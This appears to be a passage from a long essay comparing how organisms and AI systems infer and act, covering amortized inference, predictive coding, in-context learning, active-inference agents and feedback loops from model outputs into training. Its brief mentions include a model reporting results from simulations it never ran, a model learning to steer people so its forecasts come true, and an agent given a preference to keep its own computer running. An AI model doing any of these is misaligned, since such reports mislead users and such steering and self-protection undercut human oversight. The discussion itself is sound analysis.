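Wiese holds that organisms exist partly because of what they compute. If so, it may matter when the computing happens. A swimming bacterium adjusts its internal chemistry from moment to moment, whereas engineers usually finish adjusting a language model's weights before the public uses it. Machine-learning researchers distinguish two kinds of inference that roughly match these cases. In *online* or *iterative* inference, a system forms its beliefs about each observation afresh, correcting them repeatedly. In *amortized* inference, it first learns one function that turns observations into beliefs, then applies that function to each new observation. The term comes from accounting, where amortizing a cost means spreading it over a long period.

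### From the Helmholtz machine to recognition networks

Amortized inference avoids the long sum that makes exact beliefs hard to compute. In 1995 Geoffrey Hinton and others designed the *Helmholtz machine*, a neural network with connections in two directions. Its generative connections run from hidden causes down to data such as images, and its recognition connections run from the data back up to the causes. Training alternates between "wake" and "sleep" phases. In the wake phase, the recognition connections produce possible causes for a real image, and the program adjusts the generative connections to make the image more probable given those causes. In the sleep phase, the generative connections produce an imaginary image from known causes, and the program adjusts the recognition connections to recover those causes. After training, a single upward pass gives beliefs about the causes of a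 new image. The encoder of a variational autoencoder is also a recognition network.

Suppose the cell from the earlier example has a shortcut of this kind, which assigns probability 0.8 to nutrient and 0.2 to no nutrient whenever its receptor is unbound. The exact probabilities are 0.692 and 0.308, so the shortcut leaves free energy 0.03 nats above its minimum of 1.347. This excess, which results from using one learned function for every case, is called the *amortization gap*.

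Such a gap could arise because the shortcut leaves out something the cell's model includes. Suppose the receptor works badly in acidic water, where it binds with probability 0.6 if nutrient is near and 0.5 if it is not. An unbound receptor is then only weak evidence that nutrient is absent, and the exact belief in nutrient is 0.878. If unbound receptors occur equally often in both kinds of water, the single answer with the lowest average free energy is almost exactly 0.8.

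Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, separate this gap from another one. A system may only be able to hold beliefs of a simple form, such as a bell curve for each hidden cause, and the best belief of that form, $q^*$, may still differ from the exact posterior. Free energy then has three parts:

$$F=\underbrace{-\ln p(o)}_{\text{surprisal}}+\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q^*\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\big)}_{\text{approximation gap}}+\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\big)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q^*\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\big)}_{\text{amortization gap}}$$

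The cell can hold any probability between 0 and 1, so its approximation gap is zero.

Cremer and colleagues measured the gaps in trained autoencoders by optimizing the beliefs again for each image separately. With simple bell-curve beliefs, the amortization gap was 1.34 nats for handwritten digits and 37.47 nats for a simplified set of small photographs. The approximation gaps were 1.43 and 14.75 nats, so most of the shortfall on the photographs, which were harder, came from amortization. A larger encoder reduced the amortization gap for digits to 1.11 nats.

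### Predict, compare, correct, repeat

*Predictive coding* is both an influential theory of how the brain's cortex infers the causes of its input and an algorithm that runs on a computer. *Hybrid Predictive Coding* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a hierarchy of layers. Each layer predicts the activity of the layer below, and the lowest predicts the sensory data. When a prediction is wrong, the error travels back up and changes the activity that produced the prediction. The network then predicts again, and the cycle repeats until the activity settles.

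With one hidden cause and equal confidence in the input and the prior, the rule is

$$\dot\mu=\kappa\big(f'(\mu)\,\varepsilon_x-\varepsilon_p\big),\qquad \varepsilon_x=x-f(\mu),\qquad \varepsilon_p=\mu-\bar\mu$$

Here $\mu$ is the current estimate of the cause, $f(\mu)$ the input it predicts, $x$ the actual input, $\bar\mu$ the prior estimate and $\kappa$ the speed of correction. Suppose an animal expects an object to be 10 metres away, but its eyes indicate 14. If each correction moves the estimate by a quarter of the difference between the two errors, the estimate goes from 10 to 11, then 11.5, then 11.75, and approaches 12. At 12 both errors remain, but they cancel because the estimate is 2 metres below what the eyes indicate and 2 metres above the prior.

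The cell can use a similar loop. In the table below, each correction halves the remaining distance to the exact belief, measured in log odds. The numbers in brackets show how far the free energy is above its minimum, in nats.

| Corrections made | Starting from the prior | Starting from the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 (0.124) | 0.800 (0.030) |
| 1 | 0.818 (0.041) | 0.750 (0.008) |
| 2 | 0.761 (0.012) | 0.722 (0.002) |
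| 3 | 0.728 (0.003) | 0.707 (0.001) |

The shortcut is better than one correction from the prior and worse than two. It is also much less flexible than the loop. If a famine lowers the cell's prior for nutrient to 0.1, the exact belief after an unbound reading is 0.027, and the loop will reach it. The old shortcut still gives 0.8, and its amortization gap rises from 0.03 to 2.39 nats.

### Where the error signal goes after training

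A deployed language model resembles the shortcut, since its fixed weights turn each context into probabilities in one pass. In *Iterative Amortized Inference*, Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) illustrate kinds of amortization with objects moving on different planets. One approach is to learn a function that estimates a planet's gravitational constant from observations, then use the estimate in Newton's laws. Another is to train a single network that takes the observations and a new case and returns a prediction, without outputting the constant. Mittal and colleagues call the second approach *implicit* amortization and include in it language models that learn from examples in a prompt. Such a model doesn't output beliefs about hidden causes, so its loss has no separate amortization gap.

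A deployed model ordinarily computes no loss, because it has no correct next token to compare with. The program could still compute the surprisal of the token it draws from the model's own probabilities, but the result would not show how wrong the model is. In the example of the cat, the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.5. The slope of the loss for "mat" would be −0.5 whenever the program drew "mat" and +0.5 whenever it drew another word, which averages to zero. The same is true of every token $k$, however wrong the model's probabilities are:

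$$\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\big(p_\theta(k)-\mathbb{1}[k=y]\big)=p_\theta(k)-p_\theta(k)=0$$

The user's prompt is different because its tokens come from outside the model. As the model processes the prompt, it could compute probabilities for each next token, and software could compare these with the actual tokens to calculate a loss with little extra computation. Ordinarily, the software uses only the probabilities that follow the last token, and the prompt does not change the weights, however surprising it is.

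### Whether a prompt works as evidence

A model with fixed weights can still change its predictions in response to a prompt. It often does an unfamiliar task correctly when the prompt includes a few worked examples, an ability researchers call *in-context learning*. If this amounts to Bayesian updating, a deployed model performs inference on the spot without computing a loss.

There is good theoretical reason to expect a trained network's predictions to resemble Bayesian inference. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) sets out the known result that the Bayesian predictor achieves the lowest possible cross-entropy loss on a mixture of tasks. Suppose half the coins in a collection are fair and half land heads with probability 0.9. If a randomly chosen coin lands heads, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.643 that it is biased, so the probability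 that its next toss is heads is 0.643 × 0.9 + 0.357 × 0.5 = 0.757. This is also how often a head follows a first head across the whole collection. A network that learned this frequency would match the Bayesian prediction, whether or not it represented the two types of coin internally.

Agarwal and colleagues tested how closely small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, approach this optimum. In one task, a hidden rule paired each of 20 symbols with a different one of 20 outputs. The network saw some pairs and had to predict the output for the next symbol. After it had seen 15 different pairs, the correct prediction for a new symbol gave each of the five unused outputs a probability of 0.2. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such rules and the training set contained 100,000, so memorizing them would not have helped. For symbols the network had not yet seen, its predictions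 diverged from the exact Bayesian ones by an average of 0.0008 nats. On a second task, tracking a hidden state that changed over time, the average divergence was 0.0001 nats. Simpler feedforward networks of similar size did far worse.

Engineers can also train transformers to output probabilities for hidden causes. Fan describes work by Reuter and colleagues in which a network took in a whole dataset and returned a distribution over the hidden variables behind it. This distribution was often close to those produced by slow sampling methods that start afresh for each dataset.

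None of this shows that a large language model treats an ordinary prompt in the same way. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) makes this point about an influential 2022 result by Xie and colleagues. That result covers an ideal predictor trained on a particular mixture of artificial sources, and the paper says it is "not a theorem" about arbitrary prompts. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) cites evidence that capable transformers follow the Bayesian predictor on families of tasks like those in training but depart from it on other families.

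In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) answer no. They tested for the *martingale property*, which a Bayesian predictor must have when the order of the data doesn't matter. For example, after one head, the coin-toss predictor gives heads a probability of 0.757. If it generates the next toss from this forecast and treats the result as data, its new forecast will be 0.806 after heads and 0.606 after tails. Weighted by the probability of each result, these average to 0.757 again, because data that a Bayesian predictor generates itself gives it no new information. In three experiments, language models violated this property, and their uncertainty didn't shrink with more data as a Bayesian predictor's would.

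This is strong evidence that those models were not updating correctly about the data in the experiments. It is weaker evidence against the general theory, which predicts Bayesian behaviour for the mixture of sources that the model trained on. Order matters a great deal in real text, so a model that stays somewhat sensitive to order may be following its training distribution well. *Position* (2026), which surveys both sides, also cites a training method called Bayesian teaching that makes models' updating more coherent, and concludes that better updating is possible but doesn't happen by default.

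#### Updating in writing

More recent experiments suggest that how well a model infers depends heavily on whether it can work through the problem before it answers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) used two tests. In ProteinWorld, a model had to use up to six measurements to identify one of eight fictional proteins. The prompt contained all the probabilities it needed, so the researchers could compare its answer with the exact one. In Twenty Questions, the model had to identify an animal. The researchers calculated the probability it should assign to each animal from its own estimates of how likely each answer was for that animal, so it could fail only by being inconsistent with those estimates.

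Models released between 2024 and 2026 did badly on both ProteinWorld and Twenty Questions when they had to state probabilities straight away. By the end, the probability they gave the true answer was on average over 30 percentage points lower than that given by an ideal Bayesian that also chose its own questions. With reasoning switched on, the newer models had close to zero divergence from the exact answer in the simple version of ProteinWorld, and one of them, Gemma-4-31B, matched the ideal Bayesian throughout. In Twenty Questions, it stayed mostly consistent for up to ten answers.

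A harder version of ProteinWorld required a sum that nobody can compute exactly. Without tools, Gemini-2.5-Pro identified this problem but then gave results from simulations it had not run. When the researchers let it execute code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct answer.

So the same fixed weights can produce quick answers that violate Bayes' rule and slow ones that follow it. In the slow case, the model uses a procedure learned in training to work out the particular belief on the spot. It often checks its result, sometimes for thousands of unnecessary tokens. Unlike in predictive coding, no measured error drives each step, but this is still online inference in any ordinary sense.

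The results also bear on Hohwy's account of error, in which a belief is wrong if it conflicts with what the system's own model implies. Twenty Questions tests for almost exactly this kind of error, and language models sometimes fail it. However, an inconsistent guess about an animal doesn't endanger the language model or affect its next conversation. When Filbry and colleagues asked for related probabilities in separate chats, the answers contradicted one another in over half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single chat, Gemini-2.5-Pro gave contradictory answers in 10% of scenarios and Gemma-4-31B in one of 30.

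### Models that keep learning while they run

Some systems compute an error at run time and change in response to it. The simplest method is *test-time training*, which applies the training step to the text the model is processing. If a user's document contains "The cat sat on the mat", the software can compute the loss on the model's prediction of "mat" and adjust the weights before the model continues. The mathematics is the same whether this step happens in a laboratory or during a conversation.

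A less drastic option, used in Titans, a design by researchers at Google, is to keep most of the weights fixed and let the error change only a memory module. The memory is a small network $M$ that learns to return a value $v$ when given a key $k$, both computed from the incoming tokens. The error $\lVert M(k)-v\rVert^2$ measures how badly the memory predicted the value, and the memory changes in proportion to the slope of that error, which is called surprise in Titans. Suppose the memory is a single number, initially 0, that should return 2. If each update closes a quarter of the gap, the memory moves to 0.5 and then to 0.875, so a repeated association causes smaller and smaller changes.

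*Energy-based transformers*, introduced in 2025, keep their weights fixed while optimizing each answer. The network takes a context and a candidate prediction and returns one number, the energy, which is low if the two fit together. The program starts with a rough guess and repeatedly adjusts it to lower the energy. This is much like predictive coding, except that in predictive coding part of the error comes from an observation the network did not produce. An energy-based transformer scores its guess against the context by a standard it learned in training, so if that standard is wrong, further steps will only bring the guess closer to a wrong answer.

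In another of Wong's experiments, a router divided work among four subnetworks of differing reliability, and at step 500 the most and least reliable swapped noise levels. A standard router never recovered, ending with a loss of 0.154. A router that kept a running record of each subnetwork's recent errors detected the swap within 20 steps and ended with a loss of 0.073. Keeping that record requires correct answers to compare the subnetworks' outputs with, which the experiment supplied.

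These designs undermine any argument that language models *cannot* correct themselves online. Test-time training meets Gamal Eldin's condition of informational coupling, since the error helps determine the system's next state. But it lowers $-\ln p(o)$ by changing $p$, as the starving cell did when it learned to expect no food. Training on a page of gibberish makes gibberish less surprising to the model, which might well spoil its next answer, but the program would keep running and an operator could restore the old weights.

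Mittal and colleagues describe systems whose inference is hard to classify as either learned in advance or done on the spot. In a *learned optimizer*, a network learns in advance how to turn error gradients into good corrections, then applies the corrections one after another to a new task, so the correction step is the amortized part.

### Brains take shortcuts too

People reuse old inferences, so inferring on the spot rather than using learned shortcuts can't serve even as a rough marker of life. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, give the example of a picture that looks like random blotches until the viewer sees a dalmatian in it. After that, the viewer recognizes the dog immediately, so the visual system can hardly be solving the puzzle again each time.

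They also tested this with 146 people, who had to judge whether officers in a small army would defect. An officer would defect with probability 0.7 if their superior defected, and 0.3 if their superior stayed loyal. One of the harder questions contained an easier question as a step. When people had answered the easier question first, their answers to it predicted their answers to the harder one, though the correlation was modest (0.28). The correlation was not significant when the easier question came later. In a second experiment, people answered the harder question faster if they had already answered the easier one.

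Vision poses a more general problem for pure predictive coding, because people recognize many objects within about 150 milliseconds, which seems to leave little time for repeated cycles of correction. Tschantz, Seth and colleagues therefore propose that the brain combines both methods. In their *hybrid predictive coding*, a fast upward sweep produces a first guess, and the slower loop then refines it. The refined beliefs serve as training targets for the sweep. The right-hand column of the cell's table shows the advantage of starting from a first guess.

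They tried this on images of handwritten digits, stopping the loop whenever the average prediction error fell below a threshold. The network needed many corrections per image at first, but fewer as the sweep improved, and eventually it reached its full accuracy without any. With only 10 corrections allowed, ordinary predictive coding failed to learn, while the hybrid did about as well as with 100. The loop still helped when data were scarce, since the hybrid performed well after training on 100 images and the sweep alone did poorly. *Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference* (2026) applies the same combination to a network that must describe images with as few active elements as possible.

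In another experiment, the researchers trained the network on the lower digits until it hardly needed the loop, then switched to the higher ones. The number of corrections rose sharply. This suggests that the difference from a deployed language model is better described as a built-in error check. On familiar input, the hybrid network forms its beliefs in a single pass, just as the language model makes its predictions. But the hybrid network also predicts its input from those beliefs and measures the error, so it can detect when a single pass is no longer enough. An ordinary deployed language model has no such check in its basic cycle, though it may do something similar in its written reasoning.

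### AXIOM, which infers online without being alive

*AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent from the company VERSES that learns to play simple video games by active inference. The agent divides each frame into objects, sorts them into types, and describes their movements with a small set of patterns such as falling or bouncing. After every frame, it updates its beliefs about the current state of the game and how the game works by reducing variational free energy. If no existing pattern explains a new observation well enough, it adds one, and every 500 frames it tries merging redundant patterns. It chooses actions by expected free energy, with reward as the preferred observation. It uses no neural network or gradient descent.

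The test compared AXIOM with BBF and DreamerV3, two neural-network agents known for learning from little experience. Each agent played ten games for 10,000 steps each, and results were averaged over ten runs. BBF and DreamerV3 also learn while they play, but by gradient descent on stored experience, whereas AXIOM updates its beliefs frame by frame.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
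| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 |

AXIOM had the highest average total reward in six games, tied for the highest in two, and came last in Cross and Drive. The paper's summary that AXIOM scored higher or on par in every game is therefore overstated, but its lead in Gold and Hunt is very large. AXIOM used at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 420 million for DreamerV3. Updating its model took 18 milliseconds per step, compared with 135 for BBF and 221 for DreamerV3, but planning took AXIOM another 252 to 534 milliseconds.

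It is less clear how much of this success comes from active inference. The same team designed the agent and the games, and the games' single-coloured objects and smooth paths match assumptions built into AXIOM. The paper acknowledges that people engineered these assumptions. A version without the information-gain term, the part of expected free energy that encourages exploration, scored higher on average than the full agent in eight of the ten games. But removing the step that merges patterns cut the score in Gold from 190 to 45.

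AXIOM shows that a machine can go through the whole cycle of active inference while it runs. When the researchers changed the colours of the objects halfway through a game, AXIOM's score dipped, then recovered after it added new object types. By Hohwy's standard, it can hold beliefs that differ from what its own model implies, and it reduces the difference itself. Yet it loses only a point when it misses a ball, and the program keeps running as before on electricity that doesn't depend on the score.

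### Correction without stakes, and stakes without correction

Online correction may well be necessary for self-evidencing, because a system that never compares its predictions with anything cannot gather evidence for its model, however good that model is. An ordinary language model makes no such comparison while it generates text, apart from any checking it does in writing. Test-time training would add the comparison, but the evidence would support a model of text, and whether the computer keeps working does not depend on how well the model predicts text. Hohwy's account goes further, from evidence for a model to evidence for the system's own existence, and that step requires a model of the conditions the system needs to continue.

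*E. coli* treats warmth as a sign of low oxygen. Evolution has in effect amortized this inference, so each cell inherits the rule and normally cannot correct a false alarm. When warmth comes without low oxygen, the mistake harms the cell, which needs the right enzymes for the oxygen it actually has, but no feedback loop registers it. The bacterium also regulates much of its chemistry on the spot, and would soon die if it didn't.

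## Reducing error by acting on the world

A system can reduce prediction error by correcting its beliefs or by changing what it observes, as the cell did when it swam to a spot where its receptor bound. Some researchers think language models can't change what they observe, and that this limits what they can understand and means nothing matters to them. Others think this ability is a matter of degree, and that engineers are already adding what the models lack.

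### What passive learning might miss

*Generating meaning* (Pezzulo, Parr, Friston and colleagues, 2024) argues that brains and generative AI both use generative models but learn them very differently. An organism has to control the movements that keep it alive, so its model must capture how its own actions change what it senses, and every action tests the model. Generative AI learns passively, from data that others collected. The paper holds that intervening on the world is essential to "genuine understanding".

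A creature that acts needs to distinguish causation from correlation. Clark (2024) gives an example in *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind*. Clark's cat and furniture usually appear together, but neither causes the other. Treading on the cat's tail, however, does cause wailing and scratching.

Suppose two lights, A and B, are both on 40% of the time and both off 40% of the time, and each is on alone 10% of the time. The hypotheses that A drives B and that B drives A both fit these frequencies perfectly, with an average surprisal of 1.194 nats, so no amount of watching can separate them. But after someone switches A on by hand, B will be on with probability 0.8 if A drives B and 0.5 if B drives A. For an experimenter who began undecided, seeing B on raises the probability that A drives B from 0.5 to 0.615.

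The argument is weaker for text than for video of the lights, because people write down what happened when they intervened. A model trained on the sentence "I switched A on and B came on" learns from an experiment without performing it. Clark accepts this, and calls such writing a "verbal fossil trail" of our actions. Clark compares the model to someone who has a huge library of past experiments but can't conduct any. Such a person could know a lot about causes, but couldn't settle a question that nobody had tested.

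*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) borrows a similar example about traffic lights. A system that has learned the sequence of colours can predict the next one, but has no other knowledge to use when the light breaks. That seems right for a system trained only on working lights. However, a language model has also been trained on text about broken ones, and can suggest what to do.

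The follow-up article is more cautious. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, describe three ways to develop robots and other embodied AI:

- Engineers could keep scaling up passive training on data from people.
- They could let the systems learn by acting on their physical surroundings.
- They could have the systems learn among people, much as children pick up gestures and turn-taking before they speak.

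The three researchers accept that a passive learner might end up with equally good models if it had enough varied data, and that for many jobs it may not matter how a robot learned to do them. But they worry that a system confined to human data can't go beyond what humans know. Acting on the world could remove that limit, but it is slow and expensive, and real machines wear out. Learning through social interaction might give AI systems models of the world and norms that people share, though this remains largely untried. Interactive learning also doesn't always need a body. They give the example of a digital sports coach that learns which advice improves athletes' performance.

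### Understanding without anything to lose

According to the highlights of the 2024 article, reprinted in MindBlog's *Comparing how generative AI and living organisms generate meaning suggests future direction* (2024), interaction gives organisms "a core understanding and a sense of mattering". These are two claims, and either could be true without the other. A robot that switched lights on and off could learn which light controls which, even if the answer didn't matter to it. A bacterium's survival depends on finding food, but it presumably understands nothing about causes.

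Clark treats acting on the world separately from predicting the body's needs. An AI that acted and learned from the effects would, in Clark's view, have something closer to our grip on the world, and advertising algorithms already do this in a small way. Such an AI would still lack other things. People also predict their own thirst and hunger, and those predictions matter in a special way because they help the body to continue existing. Clark sees nothing that pushes current AI towards such predictions, but doesn't rule them out for future machines.

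*Shared worlds, shared minds* gives much the same explanation of why things matter to organisms. Organisms learn what matters to them by sensing the state of their own bodies, and they "learn while they survive". On this account, they have something to lose because they have bodies, and they act to protect it. Having something to lose may well improve an organism's model by forcing it to attend to what affects its survival, but improving a system's model through action doesn't necessarily give the system anything to lose.

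### The loop from output back to input

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, reply to the passive-AI argument, which had appeared online before its print date. They argue that language models already fit most of the active-inference framework. Training corresponds to perception, since the model adjusts to the text it receives. Its outputs correspond to the active states of a Markov blanket, because they change the world: people publish them, carry out the plans in them, feed them into other software, and pick up ideas from them. But the model mostly lacks a way to perceive these effects. A person who moves a hand sees it move at once, whereas in 2023 developers trained a new generation of a model only about once a year, and little information about the old model's effects reached the new one.

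Kulveit and colleagues expected commercial pressure to close the feedback loop between a model's outputs and its training, and described three routes, from loosest to tightest. In the first, a model's outputs end up on the internet and developers don't filter them out of the next model's training data. In the second, developers fine-tune later versions on users' conversations with earlier ones. In the third, the model learns continuously from its outputs and users' responses. Successive models must also be similar enough for a later one to recognize an earlier one's actions as its own.

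One predicted result is greater self-awareness. Someone watching dozens of security-camera feeds could struggle to tell which figure on the screens is them, and the quickest way to find out would be to wave. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Filan suggested that the viewer could look for the desk with all the monitors. Kulveit agreed that such clues work but thought they were slower and less reliable than waving.

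Kulveit also told Filan that the first route had already had a visible effect. Models from other companies often mistook themselves for ChatGPT, apparently because the internet was full of ChatGPT's conversations. This shows that model output gets into later training data, but these models had learned what chatbots are like without observing the effects of their own actions. Some companies now routinely use the second route, while the third remains unusual.

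### When a forecast makes itself true

The more striking prediction is that letting models' outputs affect their later inputs would give them a drive to change the world to match their predictions, even if nobody tried to make them agents. Whether this would happen depends on how training incorporates that feedback.

Suppose a town has two restaurants, and a model forecasts the share of diners who will choose the first. Without the forecast, diners would split evenly, but 60% of them follow it, choosing the first restaurant with a probability equal to the forecast share.

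| Forecast | Actual share | Average surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.679 |
| 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.666 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.957 |

The forecast of 0.50 is exactly right, but 0.85 has a lower loss because it leads more people to choose the same restaurant, which makes their choices easier to predict. A model that learned to exploit this would be reducing its loss by influencing where people in the town eat.

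Ordinary training wouldn't teach it to. If developers retrain the model on last year's diners, a forecast of 0.85 gives way to 0.71, then 0.63, and eventually returns to 0.50. Each round treats the recorded choices as fixed and fits the model to them. Writing $D_\theta$ for the distribution of data when a model with weights $\theta$ is influencing the world, the full slope of the loss has two parts:

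$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_\theta}\big[-\ln p_\theta(x)\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[-\nabla_\theta\ln p_\theta(x)\big]}_{\text{fit the model to the data}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln p_\theta(x)\,\nabla_\theta\ln D_\theta(x)\big]}_{\text{make the data easier to predict}}$$

Pretraining on stored text computes only the first part, not the second, which is where a drive to change the world would come from.

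The loop can still change the world without any such drive. If diners get used to wherever they ate last year, the 40% who ignore the model will split as the whole town did last year. A forecast of 0.85 then moves the share from 0.50 to 0.71, the next model predicts 0.71, and the share stays there, so a false forecast has become partly true permanently. But such feedback needn't make outcomes more predictable. If 85% of diners had originally preferred the first restaurant and the model had wrongly forecast 0.50, the share would have settled at 0.64, and the unavoidable part of the loss would have risen from 0.423 to 0.653 nats.

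So the first two routes pull the world towards a model's predictions, as Kulveit and colleagues say, but that is weaker than the model acting to reduce its error. Selection among successive models might still favour steering, even though no single training run rewards it. People can also change the world in ways that reduce a predictor's errors, without the predictor itself acting. *Shared worlds, shared minds* suggests that we might redesign homes, factories and roads to suit AI systems that cope badly with disorder.

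### Agents that see the results of their actions

Language-model agents close the loop between output and input much faster. An agent writes a command, software carries it out, and the result enters the context before the model writes anything else. An agent repairing a program can run the tests, read the error message and try again. *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* (2026) discusses agents with memory and tools alongside an active inference agent, and describes the former as comparing their understanding of a task with outside information such as experimental results. Such agents can now run experiments as well as read about them, at least when the experiments only need a computer.

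A language model working as an agent can run a command that changes a file, and so changes what the model reads next. This seems to be an action in any sense that matters here, and it weakens the claim that language models are passive. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) says that modern language models do not use actions in the formal sense of reinforcement learning or neuroscience, though it also notes agent-like methods that put actions into a model's reasoning. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) reserves its own term for systems with a body, but the loop it describes, in which actions alter the surroundings that supply the next input, also fits an agent working on files.

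Filan had raised a simpler version of this in the interview, asking why the loop isn't already closed when even a plain chatbot reads each token it produces. Kulveit answered that the loop is closed at run time, but that what happens there doesn't feed back into learning, like a short-term memory that is never stored. Kulveit also suspected that a model that had learned without the loop during its enormous pretraining would have difficulty learning causality afterwards.

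Reinforcement learning on tool use changes this, because the loop is then part of training. The model attempts a task many times, using its tools, and a checker scores each attempt. To see what this teaches, write $a_t$ for what the model does at step $t$, $h_t$ for everything before it, and $o_t$ for the tool's reply. The probability of a whole attempt is

$$\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\;P(o_t\mid h_t,a_t)$$

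The tool's replies depend on the model's actions but not directly on its weights, so when one works out how the weights affect the average reward $R$, the second factor drops out:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\Big[R\sum_t\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\Big]$$

This is the standard *policy gradient*. Unlike pretraining, it credits the model for changing what happens, but it has no term for how well the model predicted the tool's replies. Suppose an agent can either leave a faulty program alone, which it expects to fail the test again with 99% probability, or try a repair that it gives a 20% chance of success. If it does nothing and the test fails, the result has a surprisal of 0.010 nats and earns no reward. If the repair works, the result has a surprisal of 1.609 nats and earns the full reward. Training then makes the agent more likely to try the repair, whereas an agent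 that acted only to reduce its prediction error would leave the program broken.

Current agents act on the world and learn from the results, but they learn to do whatever earned the reward. Better predictions are often a means to that reward. Developers could reward predictability itself, but they would risk the dark-room problem. After training, there is usually no reward to earn, and the agent has the tendencies that past rewards strengthened.

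A defender of active inference can redescribe the reward as an observation the agent "expects". The mathematics permits this, as it does for post-training with a KL penalty, and reducing error then becomes the same as earning reward. But somebody else installed that expectation. Rafiee and Sutton ask separately whether an agent evaluates its own behaviour and whether the criteria come from the agent. They think reinforcement learning goes some way towards self-evaluation, since the agent learns how well whole courses of action turn out, but the criteria still come from outside, through the reward function. They consider active inference more agent-centred, but say that full autonomy, with standards that arise from the agent's own organization, has not been achieved.

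### Who supplies "The Missing Reward"

Wen (2025) argues in *The Missing Reward* that active inference can remove the need for external rewards. Sutton and David Silver had proposed that AI should learn mainly from its own experience, but Wen objects that someone would still have to design a reward for every purpose, so curating rewards would replace curating data. In Wen's alternative, a language model serves as the world model. It generates possible explanations of the situation and plans for responding to it, and the agent picks the plan with the lowest expected free energy.

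Wen illustrates this with an imaginary laboratory assistant that is preparing an enzyme test when an indicator turns yellow, which means the solution has become acidic. The assistant considers four plans:

| Plan | Information gain | Fit with preferences | Risk | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the acidity, then add base carefully | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Add base immediately | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
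| Ask a human for help | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Discard and restart | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

It measures first, which is sensible. The figures are illustrative, since Wen's proposal is conceptual and includes no experiments. Under Wen's own formula, which subtracts both information gain and fit with preferences, the first plan would score −1.85, but the order of the plans would stay the same.

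The preferences come from a list of weighted sentences. "No corrosive reagents should contact bench or researcher" has a weight of 0.95, keeping the enzyme active has 0.90, and finishing within 30 minutes has 0.85. Wen calls such preferences intrinsic and contrasts them with external constraints. However, someone wrote the list, and Wen notes in a footnote that people can build in their values by setting the preferences to match users' intentions.

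The preferences are also easy to turn back into rewards. Expected free energy scores an observation by the logarithm of its preferred probability, $\ln\tilde p(o)$, and a designer could use that number as the reward. If the weight of 0.95 means that the assistant prefers "no spill" with that probability, a spill scores $\ln(0.95/0.05)$, or 2.94 nats, lower than no spill. This difference is a penalty for spills, and Wen wanted to do without penalties. Wen complains that engineers who write penalties must anticipate every hazard, but so must whoever writes the preferences. A language model could apply a general sentence about safety to hazards that nobody listed, but it could do that just as well when scoring behaviour for a reward. Active inference does add a value for information, which is why the assistant measures before it pours.

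Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) say in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that designers generally have to specify an active inference agent's preferences in advance, because such agents can't usually learn what they *should* do, though the paper cites exceptions. Researchers who test these agents in standard reinforcement-learning environments often treat the environment's reward as the preferred observation.

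Torresan and colleagues also show how much the designer's choice of preferences matters. Their agents had to cross a grid of nine squares from one corner to the opposite one in four moves. Some agents preferred only the final square, while others preferred a different square at each step. With firm step-by-step preferences, all ten agents succeeded in every attempt from the eighth onwards. Agents without intermediate goals made more mistakes but discovered all six routes and learned more about how the grid worked.

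Like AXIOM, these agents keep running as before when they fail. If Wen's laboratory assistant ruins the enzyme, the laboratory loses a test, but the assistant itself loses nothing. It has only failed to satisfy a preference that a designer wrote into its model.

On the enactive view, it matters whether the agent depends on getting what it prefers, not who supplied the preference. Wen's designer could add "keep this computer running" to the list with a weight of 0.99, and the assistant might then guard its power supply with great care. Adding this preference would not create the dependence, since the computer already needs power to run. But it would be the first preference on the list to concern something the assistant itself needs.

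## Training and evolution as selection

A designer wrote the preferences of Wen's laboratory assistant, whereas an animal's preferences come from natural selection. Animals want food because those that were indifferent to it left few or no descendants. Training also strengthens whatever does well, which creates a dilemma for anyone who thinks that only organisms have something at stake. If organisms have stakes because natural selection shaped them, training may give models stakes in the same way. If they have stakes because they keep themselves going now, a machine could have them without any evolutionary past.

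The comparison has most force if training really is a kind of selection. In the mathematics, at least, the two are very close.

### One generation of selection as a Bayesian update

Suppose a population of microbes contains three types, whose members leave 1, 2 and 3 offspring on average and then die. In the *replicator equation*, a type's share of the next generation is its present frequency $x$ times its fitness $w$, divided by the mean fitness of the population. For type A:

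$$x_A^{\text{next}}=\frac{w_A\,x_A}{w_A\,x_A+w_B\,x_B+w_C\,x_C}$$

| Type | Frequency now | Fitness | Frequency × fitness | Frequency next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.294 |
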